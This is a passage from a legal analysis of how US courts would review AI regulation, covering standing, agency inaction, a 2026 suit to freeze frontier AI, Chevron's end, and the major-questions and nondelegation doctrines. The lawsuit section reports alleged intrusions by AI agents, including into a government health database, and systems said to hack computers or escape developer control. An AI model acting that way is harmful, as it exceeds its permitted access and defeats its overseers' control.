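Courts sometimes accept a small probability of harm as an injury. The most useful precedent for AI is Judge Randolph's opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The EPA had exempted some uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, from an international ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, thought the exemptions were too generous. Its expert predicted that the extra production would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

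The D.C. Circuit first dismissed NRDC's challenge to the EPA rule because the risk to any one member in any one year was trivial. It changed its mind after the EPA's expert explained that lifetime risk was the better measure. The rule gave each person a lifetime chance of nonfatal skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000 on the industry's figures and 1 in 129,000 on the EPA's. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could expect to develop cancer. The court found this enough for standing but ruled against NRDC on the merits.

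Suppose a regulator approves a model and an expert testifies that the approval adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Each person's added risk would be about twenty times the risk in the methyl bromide case, and the harm would be death rather than a treatable cancer. Under the reasoning in that case, anyone in the country could sue. An earlier D.C. Circuit decision about forest fires suggests that the worse the harm, the smaller the increase in probability a plaintiff has to show.

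One of the government's answers would be that ozone loss spreads its harm across a population, while a catastrophe concentrates it in one unlikely event. If the members' risks from ozone loss are independent, the chance that at least one of them gets cancer is above 90 per cent. With the catastrophe, no member suffers any harm in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. The 2006 opinion supports both sides, because the court called the individual risk sufficient and then immediately counted the members who would fall ill.

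The evidence would also be weaker. Both sides in 2006 relied on a single quantitative model, and their results differed by less than a factor of two. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are largely personal judgements, and they differ by orders of magnitude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, but a plaintiff would have to show how much one approval adds to that risk when other companies would go on releasing models anyway, and nobody knows how to measure this.

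Standing based on risk has also become harder to establish. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a case about tyre-pressure warnings, the D.C. Circuit required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included. A 1 in 10,000 chance of harm might fail the second requirement. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to infer from the size of a group's membership that some member would be harmed. The judges in the methyl bromide case declined to say whether a numerical test was appropriate. A court today would probably reject a bare estimate of catastrophe, but it might well accept an official test result showing that a particular model could attack the kind of system the plaintiff runs.

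### When the regulator does nothing

Even when a citizen has standing, courts are far more willing to review what an agency has done than what it has failed to do. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection because it had never approved them for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that a decision not to enforce is presumptively beyond review. The Court reasoned that an agency has to choose where to spend its staff and money, and that it isn't coercing anyone when it does nothing. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption if the statute tells the agency when it must act. The Court left open whether a plaintiff could also do so by showing that the agency had abandoned its responsibilities altogether.

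The APA lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits this power to discrete steps that the law requires. Environmental groups said that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles ruin land it had a duty to preserve. The Bureau did have that duty, but the law let it choose how to preserve the land, and the Court would not supervise its management.

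By contrast, the Supreme Court allowed a challenge in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), where the EPA had rejected a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Court held by five votes to four that courts can review an agency's refusal to make a rule, because such refusals are rarer than decisions not to enforce, more often depend on legal questions and come with a public explanation. That review is very deferential. The state had standing because rising seas were taking its coast, even though American car rules could only slow the process. The majority relied on Massachusetts's status as a state and on its statutory right to challenge the EPA's refusal. The judge in *Hunt* distinguished the case because no statute had given Hunt a comparable right. In 2023 the Court held that Texas and Louisiana could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants, so being a state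 does not guarantee standing.

Who may challenge an AI regulator's decision depends largely on how Congress designs the regulator's power. The July FRONTIER Act would allow, but not require, the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a dangerous model. A Secretary who saw alarming test results and did nothing could cite *Heckler* in defence. But under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, every approval would be an agency action that someone with standing could challenge.

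### The suit against five companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze frontier development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a state statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. It lists intrusions by AI agents during the year, including one into an Australian government health database, and quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger, including Amodei's 25 per cent figure.

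Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: developing AI systems that improve themselves, pursuing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, or systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. According to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), they want the court to forbid any system more capable than the defendants' best on the day of filing, as well as any AI-conducted or AI-directed research towards more capable AI.

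The groups say they were injured because they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They do not base their own injury on the end of the world. Diverted resources would be a poor argument for standing in federal court under *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, but Article III does not bind state courts. California's statute requires the plaintiff to have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that staff time can count if an organisation spends it on countering a practice that threatens its existing mission, and not on preparing the lawsuit. The choice of defendants also helps the groups, because OpenAI could tell the judge in *Hunt* that its competitors would carry on, but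 most of those competitors are defendants in this case too.

An order freezing AI research will be harder to get than standing. California courts can decline to apply the unfair-competition law where they would have to take over a regulator's work or settle complex economic policy, and a request to freeze an industry's research gives them reason to decline. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but objects that the complaint equates incomplete understanding of AI systems with inability to control them. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

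The groups sued the companies because, without a licensing statute, they had no regulator's decision to challenge. They also couldn't sue an agency for failing to regulate, because no agency had a duty to do so. They have therefore asked a trial judge to act as the regulator, without a technical staff or an administrative record.

State governments are doing much the same. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued in October, asking, among other things, for an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI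 can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to slow AI development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. With no regulator to weigh these users' interests against those of people who want a slowdown, one judge may hear a demand to slow AI development while another hears a demand to stop companies from slowing it.

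### Ways to let the public in

Congress could add a citizen suit to an AI statute. Since 1970 the Clean Air Act has let anyone sue a polluter that breaks its limits, or the EPA if it neglects a mandatory duty, usually after 60 days' notice. An AI version would get around *Heckler* if the statute specified when the regulator *must* act. Sixty days is a long time to wait if a model is breaking into servers, but Congress could shorten the notice period. Defending such suits also takes up agency staff time, and competitors could bring them to slow each other down.

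The constitutional limit is more serious. The statute in *Lujan* let "any person" sue, but the Court held that Congress could not excuse the conservationists from showing an injury of their own, because that would give judges the President's job of seeing that the laws are carried out. The Court confirmed this in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), where a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could sue over that error, regardless of what rights the statute gave the rest. A citizen-suit clause would therefore help the hospital with vulnerable systems, but probably not the citizen who has only an estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

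A right to petition with a deadline goes further, because anybody can use it at the agency stage and a failure to answer can be challenged like a refusal. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, any person may ask the EPA for a rule on a chemical. The agency has 90 days to answer, and a petitioner who gets a refusal or no answer can go to court. The deadline doesn't apply to the court, however. Campaigners petitioned against fluoride in drinking water in November 2016, and the EPA refused within about three months. The court ruled in their favour only in September 2024, after two trials, and even then left the EPA to decide what to do about the risk.

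Deadlines can also let petitioners set an agency's priorities. Over about four years starting in 2007, environmental groups asked the US Fish and Wildlife Service to protect more than 1,200 species, and lawsuits over missed deadlines came to dominate its work on listing species. An AI regulator with a few dozen specialists could end up answering petitions instead of testing models. A statute could reduce the load by requiring petitions to identify a particular model and attach evidence, such as an incident report.

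The third proposal is a public advocate, an official who argues for people not represented in a proceeding. Most US states have one for electricity and gas customers, with lawyers and experts who can contest a utility's figures. An AI advocate could question a developer's safety case before the regulator decides, much as outsiders can ask to intervene in nuclear licensing hearings. Article III's standing requirement does not apply inside an agency, so the advocate would not have to show an injury to take part. The office would cost money, and another round of argument would delay releases that turn out to be safe.

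A federal advocate would have difficulty taking the regulator to court. Suing a federal department would look like the executive branch suing itself, and the Supreme Court held in 1995 that an official is not an injured party merely because they disagree with another agency's ruling. Congress might expressly authorise the suit, but a President who could dismiss the advocate could also end the case. State attorneys general are more independent. Florida's case needs no injured customer as plaintiff because the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sues on the public's behalf under the state's consumer-protection and nuisance law. But a state that challenges an approval in federal court has to show an injury of its own.

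## Who decides what the regulator's statute allows?

A challenger who gets into court will often argue that the agency had no power to do what it did. Such arguments tend to depend on a few words that Congress wrote without foreseeing the dispute, such as whether a power over "models" covers the way a company distributes them. For forty years, federal courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret the statute themselves. The major questions and nondelegation doctrines further limit what an agency can do with a vague statute.

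### The end of Chevron deference

Chevron deference came from a 1984 case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act regulated "stationary sources" but didn't make clear whether a source was one smokestack or a whole factory. The EPA let states treat a whole factory as one source, so a company could add a dirty unit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site.

The Supreme Court reviewed the EPA's reading in two steps. It first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise issue. If Congress had, the Court applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the Court then asked whether the agency's reading was permissible. A court had to accept a permissible reading even if it would have read the statute differently, so the EPA won. A later administration could switch to another permissible reading. From 2005, an agency could also depart from a court's earlier interpretation,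 unless that court had held that the statute was unambiguous.

The Cato Institute reports that more than 18,000 federal court opinions cited *Chevron*. Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, studied 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 77 per cent of the time when the court applied Chevron deference and 39 per cent when it gave no deference. Part of that gap may exist because courts applied the doctrine when the agency's reading already looked sound.

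The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had objected to a rule that made them pay for the government observers on their boats. The statute let the agency require observers but didn't specify that herring boats had to pay for them. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, relied mainly on the APA, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The APA requires deference to agencies on facts and policy but doesn't mention deference on law.

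Roberts also rejected the theory behind *Chevron*, that Congress leaves a statute ambiguous because it wants the agency to resolve the ambiguity. Many ambiguities are accidents, he wrote, and judges resolve them in every other kind of case by looking for the best reading. He thought judges could do the same with technical statutes, because the parties and the agency can explain the subject to them.

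Agencies keep some influence over what their statutes mean. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), a court gives an agency's view more or less weight depending on how persuasive its reasoning is. The view counts for more if it is thorough, dates from soon after the statute passed, has stayed consistent and rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* also remain good law, though a new AI regulator would have no such decisions to rely on.

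An agency's most important remaining power to interpret its statute is the discretion that Congress has delegated to it. Some statutes tell an agency to define a term, and others use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then determines the limits of the delegation and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. How closely the court checks the agency's facts and predictions is a separate matter.

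### Decisions since 2024

The change matters most where agencies had switched between readings of a statute. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified broadband as a "telecommunications service" in 2015, as an "information service" under President Trump, and as a telecommunications service again in 2024. The D.C. Circuit upheld the first two classifications under *Chevron*, although they contradicted each other. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit decided that "information service" was the best reading and struck down the FCC's net-neutrality rules, so a future FCC cannot simply switch back.

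Agencies have also lost when they stretched an old definition to cover a newer activity. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas set aside a Food and Drug Administration rule that treated tests designed and run inside a single laboratory as medical "devices". The judge held that the word covered physical products, not professional services. An agency regulating an AI model under a product-safety law could face the same objection, since most customers use models over the internet and never receive a copy.

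Agencies can still win without deference. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court interpreted a 1968 gun law for itself and agreed with the agency, 7–2, that "firearm" could include some kits of unfinished parts. In September 2024, the Fifth Circuit upheld a minimum salary for exemption from overtime pay because Congress had told the Labor Department to "define and delimit" the exemption. In 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion despite the company's argument about the meaning of "supply chain risk". The overtime case shows how much a brief delegation can help an agency, but three cases are too few to establish how often agencies now lose.

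### An example: "unreasonable risk" and open weights

Suppose a statute lets an agency "prohibit any AI model that poses an unreasonable risk to public safety". A developer plans an open-weight release, which means publishing the numbers that determine the model's behaviour so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The agency prohibits the release. It accepts that the model is safe behind the developer's filters, but it finds that users could remove the safeguards within days and that nobody could recall the copies. The developer replies that the statute covers dangerous models, not methods of distribution, and that any danger would come from people who altered the model.

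Before 2024, the court would probably have found that Congress had not addressed open weights. It would then have asked whether "poses" could reasonably include risks from foreseeable alterations. That reading is reasonable, so the agency would have won on that point. The next administration could have adopted the developer's reading and won as well.

Today the court would choose between the two readings by looking at the ordinary meaning of "poses", whether other sections regulate release separately, and what the statute as a whole is meant to prevent. It would give weight to the agency's view if the agency had published a careful explanation soon after the law passed and kept to it. It would give much less weight to a view that first appeared in the order itself. If the court chose the developer's reading, the agency could not regulate open weights under that clause until Congress amended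 it or a higher court disagreed.

If the agency won on coverage, it would still have discretion over whether this particular risk was unreasonable. But the meaning of "unreasonable" is also a legal question, because the statute doesn't say whether the agency must weigh the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies. The Toxic Substances Control Act once left a similar question open. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban, partly because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome measures. In 2016 Congress settled part of the question by telling the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable.

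A better clause would settle coverage itself and hand over the rest expressly:

> The agency may prohibit or restrict the release of a covered model, including the publication of its weights, if in the agency's judgement the release would pose an unreasonable risk to public safety, as the agency defines that term by regulation. In defining the term, the agency shall consider the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm from versions that others have modified; whether anyone could reverse the release; the benefits of the release; and whether a less restrictive measure would be enough.

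The reference to weights removes the dispute over distribution. The words "in the agency's judgement" and "as the agency defines that term by regulation" resemble provisions that the Supreme Court cited in *Loper Bright* as examples of delegated discretion, one of which concerns safety hazards at nuclear facilities. The agency would have to consider the listed factors, and a court could check whether it did. But the agency would need to write its regulation before it could use the power, so the statute would need a separate clause for emergencies.

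### The major questions doctrine

Clear drafting matters even more when an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance, because the major questions doctrine then requires clear authorisation from Congress. The modern cases mostly concern old statutes that officials applied to new problems.

During the Covid pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned evictions across most of the country under a 1944 law that allowed measures "necessary" to stop disease from spreading. The law gave examples such as fumigation and pest extermination, and officials had rarely used it for anything beyond quarantine and bans on animals that carried disease. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court let landlords resume evictions, noting that the government's reading of the law would put almost no limit on the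 agency's power.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned EPA emission limits that power companies could meet only by shifting production from coal to gas and renewables. The statute required the EPA to identify the "best system of emission reduction", which the agency had previously taken to mean equipment and practices at individual plants. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this phrase was too vague a basis for reorganising the country's electricity supply. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it held by the same margin that a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules in an emergency did not allow the government to cancel $430 billion of debt.

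The most recent case is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring an emergency. President Trump used those words to impose tariffs on nearly every country. The Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs at all, but the justices split into what The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes as three camps:

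- Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine and found no clear authorisation.
- Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation and declined to use the doctrine.
- Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. They thought the authorisation was clear, and that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs in any case.

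The justices who apply the major questions doctrine disagree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that Congress must speak precisely when it gives away a major power. Barrett treats it as common sense about how Congress writes, so less obvious clues in a statute can be enough. In Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Max Sarinsky of New York University counts at least five votes, and possibly eight, for something closer to Barrett's view. He also counts at least five justices who would apply the doctrine only if the claimed power is new, transforms the agency's role and has great economic and political significance. The count involves some guesswork, because it includes the three justices who declined to use the doctrine.

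### Emergencies and foreign affairs

The government argued in the tariff case that the major questions doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, which exist to let officials respond to unforeseen events. An AI regulator would make the same argument about a model that has started breaking into servers. Roberts answered with a warning from 1952 that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. But a six-justice majority had already rejected the argument in *Nebraska*, so it is unlikely to help an AI regulator.

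Whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs is less settled. Kavanaugh argued that Congress deliberately writes broad statutes in this field to give the President flexibility, and that the Supreme Court had never before applied the doctrine there. He pointed out that in 2004 the Court had allowed the military to detain an American citizen under a law that authorised "force" without mentioning detention. Roberts replied that the Constitution gives only Congress the power to tax, whatever the effect on other countries. Reason's *Gorsuch Blasts Thomas, Alito, and Kavanaugh for Favoring Trump's Illegal Tariffs* (2026) reports Gorsuch's further point that climate change is also a foreign-affairs problem, yet the three dissenters had all voted against the EPA in *West Virginia*.

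*Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* lists a possible foreign-affairs exception among the questions that the case left open. This matters for AI because the government would present almost any restriction on a frontier model as a national security measure. Gorsuch accepts that the doctrine often gives way where the President has constitutional powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces. This view would help the government if it barred a foreign military from using a model. It would help much less if the government required an American company to get a licence before selling to American hospitals, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce.

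### Could an existing statute support a licence or a shutdown?

Until Congress passes an AI bill, officials who want to control a model have to find the power in an older law. Challengers would cite the pending bills as evidence that the power doesn't exist yet. The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft, would have had a Commerce Department centre evaluate models and develop voluntary standards, and had no section on emergency orders. An unpassed bill is weak evidence of what an older statute means, but in *West Virginia* the Court counted it against the EPA that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme.

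**The Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the President put defence orders ahead of civilian ones and allocate materials, services and facilities. It also lets the President gather information, a power that President Biden used in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The allocation power is closer to what a shutdown would need. Under Commerce's regulations, an allocation directive can require a company to stop producing something, but only to deal with shortages that threaten defence supplies. A model can be dangerous without causing such a shortage, and licensing software for safety would be a new use of a law about supply. A court would probably reject both a licensing requirement and a shutdown order based on the Act.

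**IEEPA** lets the President "prevent or prohibit" transactions and act through licences, so a ban would not fail for the same reason as the tariffs. But the threat must come largely from abroad, and a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property. A Chinese model would fit those conditions well. For an American model, the government might point to foreign investors, or to foreign hackers who would misuse it, but by that reasoning IEEPA would cover most large American companies. The statute also exempts "informational materials", which helped TikTok and its users defeat restrictions in 2020 and might cover some of what a model produces.

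**Export control law** gives the government its strongest existing tool. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Export control law doesn't cover an American who uses an American model at home, so it can't be the legal basis for a general licence. It can still cause a shutdown, as Anthropic discovered in June.

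*Loper Bright* requires courts to adopt the best reading of a statute, but it would be little help against an export-control order, because it rests on a section of the APA from which export controls are exempt. The requirement is therefore weakest where officials have the most power over models. A challenger could still cite the major questions doctrine, but only to help show a clear violation.

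The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair practices, meaning those likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC has used the Act against companies over their use of AI. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models built with users' pictures, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Both companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed those terms.

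The FTC could plausibly ask a judge for an urgent order against a model that was harming consumers, and the court would then examine the evidence before the shutdown. But a court would very likely see a requirement for FTC approval before release as a major question, because the FTC has never required companies to get its permission before selling general-purpose software. In August 2024 a Texas court set aside the FTC's nationwide ban on non-compete clauses, ruling that the agency had no power to make such a rule. The FTC abandoned its appeal a year later.

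None of the four statutes, then, is a sound basis for a general licensing system.

### How much power can Congress hand over?

If Congress passes a new statute, a developer can argue that it violates the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing over its legislative power. In practice, the Supreme Court has allowed a delegation if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the official, a test from a 1928 tariff case. The Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine in only two cases, both in 1935.

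Opponents of broad delegation had a chance to get the test tightened in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The statute requires the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount but sets no maximum, and the challengers called this an unlimited power to tax. The Court upheld the scheme six to three. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy the agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority. She reasoned that "sufficient" set a boundary because it barred the FCC from raising more than the programme needed.

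The emergency clause in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would almost certainly pass this test. Its policy is to stop imminent catastrophic risks. Its boundaries include the thresholds for deaths and damage, the list of incidents that count, and the expiry dates. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the risk had passed. The closest precedent is *Touby v. United States* (1991), which upheld a power to ban a drug temporarily when "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety", even though that statute did not define the hazard by any number of deaths.

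A challenger would focus on what the U.S. House bill leaves out. It requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but sets no minimum probability. It provides that the Secretary "may" act, so two equally dangerous models could receive different treatment. The bill's standard for private auditors weighs a model's benefits against its risks, but the emergency clause doesn't mention benefits. These gaps are stronger grounds for challenging a particular order as arbitrary than for challenging the bill as unconstitutional. A constitutional claim could be heard sooner, though, because the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one follows but exempts claims that the section itself is unconstitutional.

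The justices who want a stricter test might not object to the clause either. Thomas argued in the tariff case that the limits on delegation should vary with the kind of power Congress hands over (The Volokh Conspiracy, *How Should The Non-Delegation Doctrine and the Major Question Doctrine Apply*, 2026). Under his approach, courts would probably scrutinize a domestic shutdown more closely than a restriction on imports. But the FRONTIER Act would leave the Secretary mainly to find facts and apply a definition that Congress wrote, which even critics of delegation generally accept.

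The wording is more likely to cause trouble after *Loper Bright*. The bill defines an imminent risk as "present or impending" and does not leave the definition to the Secretary. If a laboratory found that a model could help design a pathogen but that nobody could produce the pathogen for another year, a court would decide for itself whether the risk was "impending". If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the bill requires a final order to include an assessment that applies them. Publishing those methods early would give a court more reason to give weight to the Secretary's reading under *Skidmore*.

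### Does this return policy to Congress or disable regulators?

Supporters of these doctrines argue that elected legislators should make the large choices about AI. A statute needs the agreement of both chambers and usually some members of both parties, so it is harder to reverse than an official's reading of an old law. Gorsuch ended his opinion in the tariff case by calling the legislative process a "bulwark of liberty" that the losing side would one day appreciate. Developers and their customers also benefit when the reading of a law stays the same after a new president takes office. An official who wanted to punish a company would also find it harder to use a power that Congress had never clearly granted.

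Opponents reply that Congress can't anticipate what regulators will need. At the oral argument in *Loper Bright*, Kagan used the example of a future AI statute and suggested that Congress would want people who understand AI to fill the gaps. According to Lawfare, she thinks the major questions doctrine lets the Court frustrate laws in which Congress deliberately gave officials flexibility. Dewey and Jenks (2024), in *Loper Bright Relentless Summary*, see the end of *Chevron* as part of the Court's wider effort to limit agencies that protect health, safety and the environment. E&E News' *Supreme Court Chevron ruling hamstrings the executive branch* listed rules to constrain AI among those at risk.

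The opponents are right that developers release new frontier models every few months, far faster than Congress has moved on the pending AI bills. If existing law doesn't cover a new danger, the public may wait years for a law that does. But the doctrines do little to stop Congress from giving a new agency broad, adaptable powers in plain words, and *Consumers' Research* shows that the Constitution leaves Congress ample room to do so.

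Congress can also create the problem itself. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If better training methods made dangerous models possible below the threshold, the agency could not regulate them without a new statute, even if courts deferred to it under *Chevron* or any other doctrine. The adjustable limits in the AI Kill Switch Act avoid this problem.

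When courts read statutes more strictly, officials have another reason to rely on private requests and export controls. Without a clear AI law, doctrines meant to return decisions to Congress may encourage officials to make those decisions in ways that courts can hardly review.

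## How closely do courts check technical judgements, and does this slow regulators down?

Since *Loper Bright*, judges have decided for themselves what a regulator's statute means, but they still defer considerably to agencies on facts and predictions. Many disputes about AI models would be factual or predictive. For example, a regulator might conclude from a laboratory test that a model can break into hospital networks, and the developer might reply that the test doesn't show this. The court would check the regulator's explanation against the administrative record rather than rerun the test.

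### Two tests for facts and reasoning

The APA's default is arbitrary-and-capricious review, which applies to most rules and to orders that an agency issues without a formal hearing. When a statute requires a trial-type hearing, the court also asks whether "substantial evidence" supports the agency's findings. Despite its name, this standard is fairly low. The judge has to look at the evidence on both sides, but evidence is substantial if a reasonable person could accept it as adequate, even if the judge would have made the opposite finding. In 1984 the D.C. Circuit held that both tests require the same amount of factual support. After a formal hearing, however, the agency can rely only on evidence from that hearing, which the other side has had a chance to contest.

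Under both tests, the judge starts with the reasons the agency gave when it decided. The judge checks whether those reasons cover the factors Congress made relevant, then whether the record supports the findings, and then whether the findings lead to the agency's choice. The judge also looks at how the agency dealt with serious objections and obvious alternatives. If the agency made a mistake, the judge finally asks whether it could have affected the outcome.

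### Airbags and buried waste

Two Supreme Court decisions from June 1983 show how strict and how lenient this review can be. The strict one concerned car safety. In 1977 the Transportation Department required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, expecting carmakers to put airbags in 60 per cent of them. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, mostly of a type that owners could permanently detach. The department's safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), decided it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use and cancelled the requirement, which would have cost about $1 billion.

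Justice White wrote in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983) that a decision is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or gave one too implausible to attribute to a difference of expert opinion.

The Court found unanimously that NHTSA had committed the second fault. If detachable belts didn't work, the obvious response was to require airbags, which the agency considered effective. Its decision did not discuss that option. NHTSA's defenders later offered reasons, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the Court refused to consider them because the agency had not given them when it made the decision.

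The Court also rejected NHTSA's reasoning about belts, by five votes to four. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. The agency thought these drivers were not typical, and White accepted that judges should be most hesitant to intrude on questions such as whether a field study generalises. But NHTSA had overlooked the effect of inertia, since a driver must fasten a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt, once attached, keeps working until somebody detaches it. White held that an agency may act on serious uncertainty but can't merely recite the words "substantial uncertainty". It must explain the evidence it has, and usually why it is acting before looking for more.

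The lenient decision, *Baltimore Gas*, came 18 days earlier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the instruction without dissent, and Justice O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

Agencies' lawyers like to quote that line, but O'Connor gave two other reasons. First, the Commission had made the assumption only for licensing individual plants, and was studying waste disposal separately. Second, the assumption was one entry in a table that overstated other harms, for example by supposing that all the radioactive gases in spent fuel would escape before the site was sealed. The Commission had also published the ways in which the assumption might be wrong. Its staff had estimated how often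 a meteor large enough to damage the site would strike a given square kilometre (once in 50 trillion years). NHTSA, by contrast, lost because it had not discussed the main weaknesses in its reasoning.

### Three recent decisions

*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) made review stricter. The EPA had written a plan to cut ozone pollution that drifts from 23 states into their neighbours. Courts then blocked an earlier step in the process for 12 of those states, which took them out of the plan. The Supreme Court suspended the plan by five votes to four because the EPA had not said why the same pollution controls would still make sense with fewer states (Howe, *Supreme Court blocks EPA’s ‘Good Neighbor’ air pollution rule*, 2024). Justice Gorsuch wrote that there might be an explanation, but "it does not appear in the final rule" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Grants Stay Suspending EPA’s “Good Neighbor”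 Emissions-Regulation Plan*, 2024). Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought the EPA would have issued the same plan for fewer states.

FDLI's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* describes the objection that stopped the plan as a single oblique reference within one public comment. Lienke (2025) observes in *Every Court Everywhere All at Once* that agencies can now be sued for failing to discuss their risk of being sued. An AI regulator would have good reason to answer every point in a developer's submission, however minor it looked.

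*FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) is the closest precedent for refusing to approve an AI model. Makers of sweet-flavoured e-cigarette liquids needed the FDA's permission to sell them. *FDA's Vape Ban Hits the Right Note* (Hull, Clissold and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of refusals at about 1.2 million products from 320 applicants. The agency found too little evidence that sweet flavours helped adult smokers quit cigarettes more than tobacco flavours did, and young people plainly liked them. The applicants objected that, under FDA guidance, they should not expect to need long-term studies. Under an internal memo from July 2021, applications without a randomised trial or a long-term cohort study would probably fail, but a memo in August replaced it and allowed other rigorous studies.

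The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim that the FDA had unfairly changed its evidence standard for e-cigarettes. An agency that changes its position must show that it knows it is changing, give good reasons, and consider anyone who seriously relied on the old position. But the FDA's guidance had been so noncommittal that it set no earlier position. The agency had also refused to read the applicants' marketing plans, and it no longer disputed that this was an error. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025), the justices told the appeals court to reconsider whether the error was harmless. They warned that a court should generally send a decision back if it rests on a bad reason, even when the agency would probably make the same decision again.

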